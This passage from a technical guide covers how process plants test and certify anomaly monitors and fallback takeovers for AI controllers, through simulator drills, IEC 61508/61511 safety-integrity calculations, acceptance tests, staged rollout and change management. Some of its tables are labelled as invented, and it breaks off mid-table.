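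Testers can inject a listed fault into a training simulator without telling the crew which one, then record when the crew notices the alarm, identifies the cause and takes an action that works. These results are invented:

| Crew | Noticed the alarm (minutes) | Identified the cause (minutes) | Took effective action (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
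| D | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| E | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The crews took an average of 5 minutes to act effectively, which matches the takeover time assumed earlier, but two of the five were slower, and their problems need different remedies. Crew D saw the alarm at once but struggled to find the cause, so a message listing the readings that triggered the alarm might help. Crew E ignored the alarm for 4 minutes, perhaps because earlier alarms had been false.

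In some sessions, the remedy should fail, as in Angela Summers's example, where the inlet valve does not close. Others should start after a long period of AI control, with the valves where the AI controller left them. A crew that no longer adjusts the valves by hand, as at ENEOS, may need time to work out what the controller has been doing.

Simulator sessions can easily overstate how well operators respond, because people in a test expect something to go wrong. On the real plant, by the earlier estimate, only about 1 in 550 of the monitor's alarms would be genuine. No session can reproduce that ratio, but testers can compare crews that receive several false alarms before the real one with crews that receive none. If the false alarms add 3 minutes to the response, the permitted detection delay must shrink by 3 minutes or the alarm budget must be tighter.

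The simulator should also produce the plant's other alarms. Summers warns that a disturbance spreading through connected equipment can set off a surge of alarms just when the operator most needs clear priorities. Running the same fault with different alarms suppressed shows which ones delay the diagnosis.

The number of crews limits what such tests can prove. Supporting a claim that crews fail less than 10% of the time would take 29 independent sessions without a failure, and few plants have 29 crews. Repeating the fault with the same crew adds little evidence, since they will recognise it the second time. For a fault that leaves only a few minutes to respond, an automatic switch is easier to validate because testers can run it hundreds of times.

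## What functional-safety standards allow and require

Once a team knows how often its monitor catches a fault, it may want to count the monitor in the plant's risk calculations. Two international standards set the rules for this. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in every industry, and manufacturers use it to design and certify products. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants and is mainly for the companies that design and run them. The current editions date from 2010 and 2016, respectively, and neither has specific rules for learned monitors.

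### What a protective function has to achieve

Both standards set requirements for a whole function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. "Stop the reactor's heating if the pressure reaches 4.0 bar" is one function. The hazard analysis determines how reliable it has to be, and engineers express the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the limits for each level:

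| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the function. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) applies to functions that average less than one demand a year. A function that fails once in 200 demands has a PFD of 0.005 and reduces the risk by a factor of 200. For more frequent demands, engineers use dangerous failures per hour instead. A monitor with two real faults a year to detect, as in the earlier example, would need this measure. Even SIL 1 would allow no more than one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

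These figures mainly cover random failures, such as a valve wearing out. Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, design or program, and they cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Most of a monitor's misses are systematic, because fixed software gives the same output each time it receives the same readings. IEC 61508 addresses such faults by setting requirements for the development process, with stricter methods at higher SILs. A component's systematic capability, also rated from 1 to 4, is the highest SIL that its development supports.

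The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) is a guide for assessors of safety software. Under the guide, designers should combine a component with others if its systematic capability is too low for the function. The recommended independence of the assessor increases from an independent person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

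In a proof test, technicians exercise a safety function at set intervals to find hidden failures, for example by closing a trip valve once a year. In fault-insertion testing, engineers deliberately cause a failure, such as a broken wire, and check that the diagnostics detect it. IEC 61508-2 includes this technique for validating systems that claim a diagnostic coverage of at least 90%. Fault injection in a virtual plant uses the same idea.

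### How much risk reduction a monitor can earn

The credit available depends on what the monitor does:

| Role of the monitor | Credit available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice that no risk calculation relies on | None | It must not interfere with the safety functions |
| Acts as a protection layer outside the safety instrumented system | Risk reduction of up to 10 | Independence from the cause and the other layers |
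| Detects failures in a safety function's own equipment | Diagnostic coverage | A timely response to each alarm |
| Forms part of a safety function | SIL 1 or higher | Compliance with IEC 61511, including the monitor's software |

The limit of 10 comes from clause 9.3 of IEC 61511, which a Kenexis podcast episode explains. It applies to any protection in the basic control system that does not itself meet the standard. To claim more, a plant has to design and manage the monitor as a safety function. HSE's *Functional safety* gives a reason for caution, noting that designers normally build control systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents.

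Plants often combine such claims using layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating cause by the PFD of each independent layer. Suppose an AI controller wrongly closes the hydrogen vent once in ten years, and a trip with its own transmitter has a PFD of 0.022. The hazardous event then happens about once in 450 years (0.1 × 0.022 = 0.0022 a year). If the company's limit is once in 1,000 years, the trip alone is not enough. Adding a monitor with a risk reduction of 10 would reduce the frequency to about once in 4,500 years.

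The plant cannot solve this problem by assuming that the AI controller almost never fails. Under IEC 61511, if a control system does not meet the standard, the plant must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years.

The plant also has to justify the monitor's risk reduction factor of 10, which requires the whole response to succeed at least 90% of the time. If the monitor detects the fault in time in 95% of cases and the takeover then works in 90% of those, the response succeeds in 85.5% of cases. The 14.5% failure rate gives a risk reduction factor of only 6.9. This brings the example to about once in 3,100 years, which still meets the limit, but a plant that assumed a factor of 10 would have overstated its protection.

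According to Kenexis, clause 9.3 also limits each scenario to two items from the basic control system. If the AI controller causes the event, it counts as one and the monitor counts as the other, so the plant could not also claim the ordinary high-pressure alarm as protection if that alarm runs in the same control system.

Independence is harder to show for an anomaly monitor than for a simple trip. Kenexis warns that a hot standby, a second control processor ready to take over, does not count as redundancy under the standard. A monitor that shares a computer or power supply with the AI controller has a similar problem.

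Shared sensors are even harder to justify. The acetone plant's monitor reads the same pressure transmitter as the controller, so a strict assessor might give it no credit for detecting faults that make that transmitter read low. As described earlier, the monitor did confirm this fault quickly when it began suddenly, because the pressure no longer agreed with the other readings. To claim credit, the team would have to show that the monitor can detect this disagreement in every condition the claim covers. A second transmitter on a separate connection would be much easier to justify.

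A monitor with a risk reduction of 10 or less falls below SIL 1, where most of IEC 61511 does not apply. It still needs proper management. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* describes what UK inspectors expect of such systems:

- competent staff and a clear specification of the function
- independence from the control system wherever reasonably practicable
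- accurate engineering documents
- regular inspection, maintenance and testing
- control of changes, including access to the software and backups

A monitor labelled "advisory" may still have to meet functional-safety requirements. When a plant has not finished its risk assessment, HSE tells inspectors to treat an instrumented system as a safety function if its action helps prevent an event that could cause serious injury.

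### Diagnostic coverage by failure rate

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a diagnostic detects. If λᵢ is the dangerous failure rate of fault type i, and cᵢ the share of those failures that the monitor detects in time, then

$$DC = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose a pressure trip can fail dangerously in ten ways, and fault injection shows that the monitor always detects nine of them. The rates below are illustrative:

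| Fault types | Dangerous failures per million hours | Detected by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Five transmitter faults | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four faults in the logic and wiring | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trip valve stuck open | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The monitor detects nine of ten fault types, but its coverage is 2.0 ÷ 5.0, or 40%. It misses the stuck valve because a trip valve stays open in normal operation, so no reading changes when it seizes. If the monitor had instead missed only one of the transmitter faults, with a rate of 0.3, its coverage would have been 94%.

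To estimate diagnostic coverage, the team therefore has to measure the detection rate for each fault type and weight the rates using reliability data, rather than average detection over the whole test campaign. The measured rates are also uncertain. After 29 runs of one fault type without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the monitor detects more than 90% of that fault type's occurrences. To make that claim for all nine types together, the team would need 50 runs of each without a miss. The supported coverage would then be 36% (0.9 × 40%).

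#### From coverage to failure on demand

Coverage matters because undetected failures remain until the next proof test. Let λ_DU be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between tests. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λ_DU τ. A failure is equally likely at any point between them, so on average it lasts for half the interval. For a single channel,

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda_{DU}\,\tau}{2}, \qquad \lambda_{DU} = (1 - DC)\,\lambda_D$$

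where λ_D is the total dangerous failure rate. The approximation works when λ_DU τ is well below 1. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the pressure trip gives these results:

| Claimed coverage | Undetected failures per million hours | PFD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.022 | SIL 1 |
| 40%, weighted by failure rate | 3.0 | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| 90%, counting fault types | 0.5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |

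Counting fault types instead of failure rates makes the trip look six times as reliable as it is. Testing the trip every six months without a monitor would give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.011, slightly better than testing it once a year with the monitor.

The formula assumes that each proof test finds every hidden failure. If the test finds only 90% of them and the rest stay hidden for ten years, the PFD without a monitor almost doubles, from 0.022 to 0.042.

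A SIL requires more than a low PFD. Testing the trip every three months would bring its PFD to 0.0055, within the SIL 2 range, but IEC 61508 also limits how far a plant can rely on a single device. One of its two methods for setting this limit uses the share of a device's failures that are safe or detected. If the trip valve also has 2.0 safe failures per million hours, that share is 40% (2.0 ÷ 5.0). In the table that Lundteigen reproduces, a single simple device with a share below 60% can support only SIL 1. The other method would allow one valve at SIL 2 in this low-demand function, but it requires failure rates from well-documented field experience.

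The plant must not count the same monitor twice. If the monitor's alarms have already reduced the trip's PFD from 0.022 to 0.013, the monitor is no longer an independent layer, and the plant should not also claim a factor of 10 for it. The earlier example used 0.022 for this reason.

### When an alarm counts as detection

Under the standards, a failure that sets off a monitor's alarm counts as "detected" only if the alarm leads to a response. Lundteigen accepts either of two responses: the plant corrects the failure quickly compared with the time available to deal with a hazardous event, or the detection forces the plant into its safe state.

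Suppose the monitor finds every transmitter, logic and wiring fault within minutes. If repairs take 72 hours and the plant keeps running without extra protection, these faults add only 0.00014 to the PFD (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 72). If the alarms go unanswered for six months, the faults add 0.0088 and the PFD returns to 0.022, the same as with no monitor.

The process safety time imposes a stricter limit if the monitor has to stop a fault that is already developing. In the transmitter example, an alarm after 14 minutes does not count because it leaves the fallback too little time to act. Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors should check that diagnostic timing accounts for both the process safety time and the repair time.

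The response also has to be part of the plant's procedures. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist for cases where a fault in a safety-critical input does not trip the plant. One item is whether the fault alarm is itself a safety-critical alarm, with the operator's action clearly defined. A monitor that reports only "anomaly score high" would probably fail this check, because the operator cannot tell which safety function has stopped working.

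### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, IEC 61508-3 does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. But she defines "not recommended" as meaning that the standard strongly advises against a method and that anyone who still uses it should justify the choice.

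The entry in the standard is also narrowly titled "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it does not clearly cover a monitor that only detects a fault and raises an alarm. However, Analog Devices points out that another part of the standard suggests AI may efficiently support supervisory actions in diverse channels, meaning separate paths that protect the plant in different ways. A learned monitor alongside a conventional trip resembles this arrangement.

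The more serious obstacle is justification. Lundteigen names four properties in IEC 61508-3 that are hard to achieve with AI. They are also harder for some monitors than for others:

| Property | PCA monitor | Neural-network monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A correct specification | The formulas are explicit, but training data define "normal" | Training data define both "normal" and how the monitor recognises it |
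| Freedom from design faults | Engineers can check the formulas, the directions and the limits | Engineers can check the code, but hardly the learned weights |
| Simplicity | An engineer can trace a high Q to particular readings | Tracing a score usually needs further tools |
| Predictable behaviour | The score follows a known formula for any input | The score may be meaningless for unfamiliar inputs |

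A material balance does better than either because its specification is a physical law. A team that wants safety credit therefore has good reason to choose the simplest monitor that meets the requirement, even if a neural network scores slightly better in simulation.

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical testing could in theory handle such software, but he describes its use for safety software as controversial.

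### Which practices carry over to a learned monitor

| Existing practice | Use for a learned monitor |
|---|---|
| Requirements traced to hazards | Carries over directly |
| Independence from the cause of the hazard | Carries over directly, though shared inputs make it harder to achieve |
| Fault insertion | Carries over directly, using the virtual plant and then real hardware |
| Documented evidence and independent assessment | Carries over directly, with the training data and the model version included |
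| Coverage calculated from component failure modes | Needs operating conditions and controller failures as well |
| Periodic proof tests | Need current plant data as well as stored faults |
| Failure rates from reliability data | No counterpart for the learned model itself |

**Component failure modes.** For a conventional device, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out which failures the diagnostics detect. That list is the same at any throughput, but a learned monitor may detect a stuck valve when the plant runs at 70% throughput and miss it at 100%. For each fault type, engineers therefore need separate detection results for different operating conditions, weighted by how often those conditions occur. The list must also include the unsafe controller commands identified by System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

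The 61508 Association's guide lists deleted, inserted, reordered, corrupted and delayed messages as faults that assessors should look for in the data link. Testers can inject all of these in the virtual plant.

**Proof tests.** A proof test of a valve is useful because the valve may have changed since the last test. If the monitor's software has not changed, replaying the same stored fault will give the same result every year, even if a fouled condenser or a new feedstock means the monitor no longer works on the real plant. The periodic test should therefore also count false alarms on recent normal data and run faults on a recalibrated virtual plant. Technicians should check that every input still comes from the right instrument.

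IEC 61511 requires an independent functional safety assessment before start-up and further assessments at regular intervals during operation. Lundteigen gives five years as an example interval, during which a monitor that retrains every night would change more than 1,800 times. The plant should either freeze the model or treat each retraining as a modification that needs a review and new tests.

**Failure rates.** Engineers estimate a transmitter's failure rate from many similar transmitters in service. A learned model does not wear out at random, so it has no equivalent rate, but the team can estimate how often it misses faults drawn from a stated range of conditions. The earlier calculation required 29 clean runs to support a miss rate below 10% and 299 for one below 1%. These rates match the upper limits of SIL 1 and SIL 2. The runs would support a claim to meet those limits only if they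 represented real demands and the simulator were accurate enough. They also don't measure failures of the sensors, the takeover or the valve.

Operating experience is just as difficult to use. Lundteigen reports that Exida, a certification company, suggests proven-in-use evidence should cover 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A single monitor would take more than 3,400 years to accumulate that much, and a thousand identical devices would take 3.4 years. Monitors fitted to different plants are not identical, and Lundteigen notes that upgrades can invalidate earlier field data. The 61508 Association also asks for auditable records of use and a similar operating profile, and the profile might differ when a monitor is moved to a new AI controller.

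### Standards, guidance and law for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on AI in safety-related systems. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. In a plant, these might be a learned monitor that triggers a takeover, a conventional trip behind an AI controller, and a learning program that searches for missed faults.

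The report is guidance only, so nobody can certify a monitor against it. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of accepted professional practice. He also criticises the report for describing AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. The report suggests that engineers can often check the algorithm by conventional methods. Ladkin objects that this does not fit an adaptive controller, because the learned part itself issues the commands.

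A monitor fits the description better. In a PCA monitor, the fitted directions and limits are the model, and the program that calculates T² and Q is the algorithm. But Ladkin says a safety argument must establish that the model is accurate in the situations that lead to a hazard, and checking the program would not show this.

The **ISO/IEC TS 22440** series is meant to turn the original report into a technical specification, which can contain requirements. BSI, the UK standards body, describes the series' scope as unchanged from the report. ISO/IEC registered part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 3, on examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. A team can use the drafts to prepare, but should not yet present them as an agreed standard.

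The guidance from CISA and its partners, dated 3 December 2025, is voluntary. CISA notes that current international AI standards are mostly aimed at office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. It recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production systems with hardware in the loop, and only then in production. It also recommends that plants add the AI system's new failure states to their existing safety procedures. For a monitor, these would include a lost data feed, an outdated model and a failed takeover.

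The guidance focuses on machine learning and language models, but CISA says operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models. A team can therefore use it for PCA without settling whether PCA counts as AI.

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A monitor that shuts down a compressor and continues to learn in service would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the wording covers a model that stops learning before delivery. The law applies to machinery, so a monitor used only on a distillation column may fall outside it.

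The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, event logs, human oversight and robustness. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and its preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of such components. A learned monitor at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk. The list does not include ordinary chemical plants.

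The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products under other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports both new dates.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability and Safety of Critical Infrastructures* (2022) argued that the proposed Act might help by allowing AI in industrial uses where it had been forbidden. But complying with the Act does not change what IEC 61508 recommends, and a plant may have to satisfy both.

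### The case for and against a safety credit

Supporters of crediting a monitor with risk reduction can point to faults that conventional protection misses. For example, a high-pressure trip that shares a pressure transmitter with a control loop does not act if the transmitter reads too low. A monitor that compares related readings may then be the only automatic protection that can detect the fault. A plant also has more reason to test and maintain a monitor that its risk calculation depends on.

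Lundteigen describes how engineers in the 1980s doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. They considered software less transparent than relays, harder to verify and too easy to change. The industry later developed methods to address these concerns, and programmable safety systems brought better diagnostics. Learned monitors might follow the same path, although engineers cannot review a neural network's weights line by line as they can a programmable controller's logic.

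The main argument against giving the monitor credit for risk reduction is that the evidence comes largely from simulation and may not hold on the real plant. The monitor can also become less accurate as the plant changes, even if no component fails. Credit based on detection alone would ignore slow responses from operators who have seen many false alarms.

In the vent example, claiming a factor of 10 for the monitor would let the company meet its limit without improving the trip. Testing the trip every three months instead of every year would also meet the limit, at about once in 1,800 years, without any claim for the monitor. More frequent tests may interrupt production, but engineers can verify their effect much more easily than a learned model.

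A credit of up to 10 is easier to defend for a frozen, well-tested monitor that covers a specific fault and has an independent trip behind it. The evidence for learned monitors is too weak to justify removing that trip or lowering its SIL. For faults that a conventional trip cannot detect, the plant should first consider a separate transmitter or a material balance, and seek credit for a learned monitor only if neither would work.

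## Acceptance tests and the move to the live plant

Acceptance tests check whether a monitor that has passed its simulated tests also works once installed, reading the right instruments over a real network. The plant can then give the monitor and the AI controller more influence in stages, and go back a stage if the evidence is poor.

### Factory and site acceptance tests

Process plants already have a routine for accepting new control systems. *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), the third edition of the standard IEC 62381, defines the four tests below. The last column shows how each applies to a monitor.

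| Test | Place | What it demonstrates | Use for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test (FAT) | Usually the vendor's site | The system or component meets its specification | The delivered software reproduces the alarms from the simulation campaign |
| Factory integration test (FIT), optional | The vendor's site | Subsystems work together as specified | The monitor, AI controller and control system exchange the right signals |
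| Site acceptance test (SAT) | The plant | The installation meets its specifications and instructions | The right version is running, with the right limits, inputs and units |
| Site integration test (SIT) | The plant | All components work together | An alarm reaches the operator's screen, and a takeover command reaches the fallback |

The owner, buyer and vendor agree in advance who does what. Any problem goes on a punch list, with the correction needed, the party responsible and the completion date.

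The IEC standard does not cover commissioning, loop checks (tests of the path between each field instrument and the control system) or the validation of safety instrumented systems. It also leaves out advanced process control, which it defines broadly as techniques that go beyond single-loop control. An AI controller that moves several valves fits that definition, and a monitor that compares 42 signals might too. A team can use the standard's checklists to confirm that the monitor is properly installed, but it has to write its own tests of fault detection.

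Mistakes are best found at the factory, where the vendor can connect the delivered software to the virtual plant without risking production. Testers need not repeat all 3,325 runs of the worked campaign. Fifty might be enough if they include every listed fault and reuse the campaign's seeds, so that testers can compare alarm times. If an alarm that took 1 minute in the campaign takes 11 minutes at the factory, the monitor still meets a 12-minute limit, but the delivered software is behaving differently from the version that passed. It may have lost an input or have the wrong alarm limit.

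IEC's factory checklist also includes restarts and switching between redundant units. A detector that averages readings over 30 minutes has no complete average until that long after a restart. Testers should start a fault during that period and check that the operator's screen shows the monitor as unavailable.

### A sample test sheet

This sheet turns the requirement for the low-reading pressure transmitter into one factory test:

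| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect a reactor pressure transmitter that reads low |
| Versions | Version numbers of the monitor, AI controller and virtual plant; alarm limits T² = 67.9 and Q = 5.07 |
| Initial state | AI controller in control, throughput 100%, pressure setpoint 3.0 bar, two hours of steady operation, no active alarms |
| Injected fault | After two hours, the transmitter's reading drops by 1.2 bar and keeps that error; the AI controller and the monitor both receive the faulty reading |
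| Check on the injection | The reading is about 1.2 bar below the true pressure, and the hydrogen vent starts to close |
| Expected alarm | "Reactor pressure disagrees with related readings", with the transmitter's tag, on the operator's screen |
| Time limit | 12 minutes from the start of the fault |
| Pass criterion | The alarm appears within the time limit, with no alarm before the fault and none in the matched normal run |
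| Record | Times of the first high sample, the monitor's alarm and the message on the screen; alarm time for the same seed in the campaign |
| If the test fails | Add it to the punch list, correct the problem, and repeat every test that uses the pressure reading |

The test should reuse a seed for which the campaign's normal run had no alarm. With a new seed, a monitor that just met its budget of three false alarms a day would have a 22% chance of raising one in the two hours before the fault and failing the test by chance.

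The time limit also has to be current. If step tests on the real reactor have reduced the permitted delay to 7 minutes, as in the earlier example, the sheet must list 7 minutes.

### Stages on the live plant

The order below resembles ENEOS Materials' rollout, with signal injection added to test the monitor.

| Stage | Start when | What it can reveal that the simulator could not | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
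| Replay of historical data | The monitor has passed its factory test | False alarms from real noise, seasons and maintenance; response to past incidents | It exceeds the alarm budget or misses a recorded fault on the list: refit it and repeat the simulated faults |
| Shadow operation | The replay is within budget, and both site tests have passed | False alarms on live data; late, missing or swapped signals | It exceeds the budget: return to replay. An input is wrong: repeat the site tests |
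| Signal injection | Shadow alarms are within budget, and injected values cannot reach the controls or trips | Detection in the plant's present noise; the real delay from fault to screen | It misses a fault it caught in simulation, or detects it much later: return to the virtual plant |
| Advisory use | The monitor has detected the injected faults, and operators have a written response to each alarm | How operators respond during real work; how the plant behaves at the AI controller's settings | Operators ignore alarms, or have good reason to reject much of the AI's advice: return to shadow operation |
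| Closed loop on a small section, with narrow limits | The fallback has taken over successfully on the live plant, and independent trips are active | How the AI controller and the real process affect each other | A takeover fails, the AI causes a trip, or the monitor misses a fault: return to advisory use |
| Wider use | The small section has run well through different seasons, and the fault tests pass with the wider limits | Rare conditions, ageing and interactions between sections | Any of the same failures occurs: return to the small section |

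#### Replay and shadow operation

In a replay, testers run the monitor on archived readings in their original order. In *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes (2021), a government body, asks for normal data from day and night, from steady and changing operation, and from different seasons. It also asks for few missed faults, an alarm by a set time and an alarm rate that operators can handle, but each plant has to choose its own numerical targets.

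Many archives store a new reading only when the value has changed by more than a set amount, which makes the replayed signal smoother than the live one and can lead testers to underestimate noise. Most of the records also come from the old controller, so a monitor fitted to simulated AI control may raise alarms on healthy data. Testers can check for this by running the same records through a second version of the monitor, fitted to the old controller. If that version also exceeds the false-alarm budget, the change of controller is not the only problem.

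In shadow operation, the monitor reads live signals, but its alarms go only to a log. Engineers should investigate each alarm before calling it false, because some may point to real faults that nobody had noticed. Suppose the monitor raises 60 false alarms in 30 days. That averages two a day, which is within the daily limit of three. But if 40 of them came just after operators switched pumps, several may have fallen within the same 10 minutes and exceeded the short-term limit.

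The formulas for false-alarm rates give the number of days the team needs for a given bound, but 30 summer days are no evidence about the rate in winter. If the old controller is still running the plant during those days, the team will also have to count false alarms again under AI control.

#### Injecting signals while the plant runs

Few real faults occur during shadow operation, so testers can add simulated ones to the monitor's copy of the live signals while the plant runs normally. The control loops, the AI controller and the trips still receive the true readings. Testers should disable the monitor's automatic takeover, tell the shift supervisor, and keep a second copy of the monitor running on unaltered signals in case a real fault occurs.

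Editing a single reading would leave out the plant's response to the fault, so testers take that response from the virtual plant. For every signal that the monitor reads, they calculate

$$y_{\text{test}}(t) = y_{\text{live}}(t) + \big[\,y_{\text{fault}}(t) - y_{\text{normal}}(t)\,\big]$$

where the values in brackets come from a simulated fault run and its matched normal run. The two runs share the same sensor noise, so it cancels and the test signal keeps only the plant's own noise.

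The transmitter that drifts by 0.05 bar an hour has an error of −0.5 bar after ten hours, but the controller has brought the reading back to 3.0 bar by closing the vent to 86% of its normal opening. The correct injection therefore leaves the pressure reading unchanged and lowers the vent signal by 14%. Subtracting 0.5 bar from the pressure reading would test a different fault, probably one much easier to detect.

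The method tests the monitor's installation and its performance in real noise. It cannot test whether the simulated response is right, and it works only if the live plant is close to the operating point used in the simulation.

#### Advisory use and the first closed loop

In advisory use, operators receive the monitor's alarms and the AI controller's recommendations and decide what to do. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik Oxeno has introduced AI models at plants in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions, which operators review before they adjust anything. The company is still developing automatic transfer of these recommendations to the control system. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard based on such a model, so a plant can benefit from a model before giving it automatic control.

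This stage also gives the monitor its first real data at the operating points the AI controller tends to select. The stage provides little evidence of how the monitor would respond to a bad command, because operators enter only settings they accept.

The first section of the plant to run in closed loop should be one that operators can run by hand, preferably with storage on either side to absorb mistakes. Before the trial, the team should switch from the AI controller to the fallback while the plant is healthy, at a time it chooses. It should also repeat the signal injections once the AI controller is running the section, since normal operation will have changed.

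Narrow limits on each command reduce the damage a bad command can do, but if the controller's commands sit at a limit half the time, the team learns little about how it would behave with wider limits. Each time the team widens the limits, it should count false alarms again and repeat the tests for faults that the AI controller might now mask.

### What ENEOS Materials and Aramco have published

The rollout at ENEOS Materials is the best documented. It began in August 2020, when JSR still owned the Yokkaichi plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulation from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it acted when problems occurred.

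The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the advisory stage, when the controller recommended settings and operators decided whether to use them. The developers tested it on a year of real plant data. Later checks on live data covered stability, product quality and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global reports that operators entered the accepted settings by hand for six months.

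The 35-day closed-loop trial followed in January and February 2022, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Before a trial, other plants should give operators written authority to stop the AI without asking.

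Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption of the controller after almost a year of testing, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. It reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control. The controller is now in routine use at the plant.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI model changed after a maintenance shutdown, which matters for retesting. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. In the later case study, it describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns or use "model" differently. If the software did change, the 35-day trial tested an earlier version.

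At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents control the removal of acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes a rollout in three phases. The company trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulated tests covered many kinds of disturbance and that the agents took over one subsection at a time. In initial results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced these figures.

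None of these accounts reports a test of a monitor. They cover product quality, energy use, stability and manual intervention, but give no detection rate, detection delay or false-alarm count. The companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

The evidence on control also comes largely from the companies. Even the Japanese government's summary isn't fully independent, because managers from Yokogawa and JSR had served together on a committee that drew up the guidelines behind it.

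The government summary includes one relevant requirement, from a separate project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks. Their controller must indicate when the plant is outside the range of conditions it was trained on, and must rarely report that the plant is inside that range when it is outside it. The summary doesn't give the permitted error rate or a test result.

These deployments are good evidence that a staged rollout can lead to years of stable AI control, but operators who follow the same steps still have to show that their own monitor works.

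### Which changes require new tests

Management of change is the formal review that a plant carries out before it alters equipment, software or procedures. For a monitor, the review should identify which test results no longer apply:

| Change | Results that no longer apply | Minimum new tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller retrained, or its limits widened | Fault masking, false alarms and handovers under that controller | Fault runs with the new controller in the loop, then shadow operation |
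| Monitor refitted, or its alarm limits changed | All its detection rates and false-alarm counts | Fault runs, replay and shadow operation |
| Sensor replaced, moved or recalibrated | Results for faults whose detection relies on that sensor | Loop check, signal injection and a new false-alarm count |
| New feedstock or product | False-alarm counts, and fault results at the affected operating points | Normal runs with the new material, then the affected faults |
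| Equipment replaced, modified or heavily repaired | Simulator calibration, time to trip and permitted delays | Step tests, recalibration and the affected faults |
| Control system or network updated | Site acceptance and integration tests | Communications, time stamps and alarm display |
| New procedures or fewer operators | Takeover times | Operator drills |

The Liaison Council asks for a new accuracy check after every large repair. It also warns that removing or modifying neighbouring equipment can affect a learned model by changing the sunlight or wind that reaches the monitored equipment. Reviewers who check only the monitored equipment would miss these changes.

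Gradual fouling doesn't prompt a change request, so the plant also needs scheduled tests. The guidelines recommend basing their frequency on production load, because heavily used equipment ages faster.

### Keeping a regression set

A regression set is a fixed collection of runs that testers repeat after each change. It should contain each listed fault at the smallest size the monitor must detect, every miss found in a search or at the plant, and the cases closest to their deadlines. It should also include normal runs that previously caused false alarms. For each case, the team stores the starting state, the seed, the software versions and the alarm time.

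If only the monitor has changed and its alarm does not trigger a takeover, testers can replay stored signals. If the AI controller has changed, they have to run the simulation again.

These invented results show what might happen after retraining a controller:

| Case | Approved version | Retrained version | Decision |
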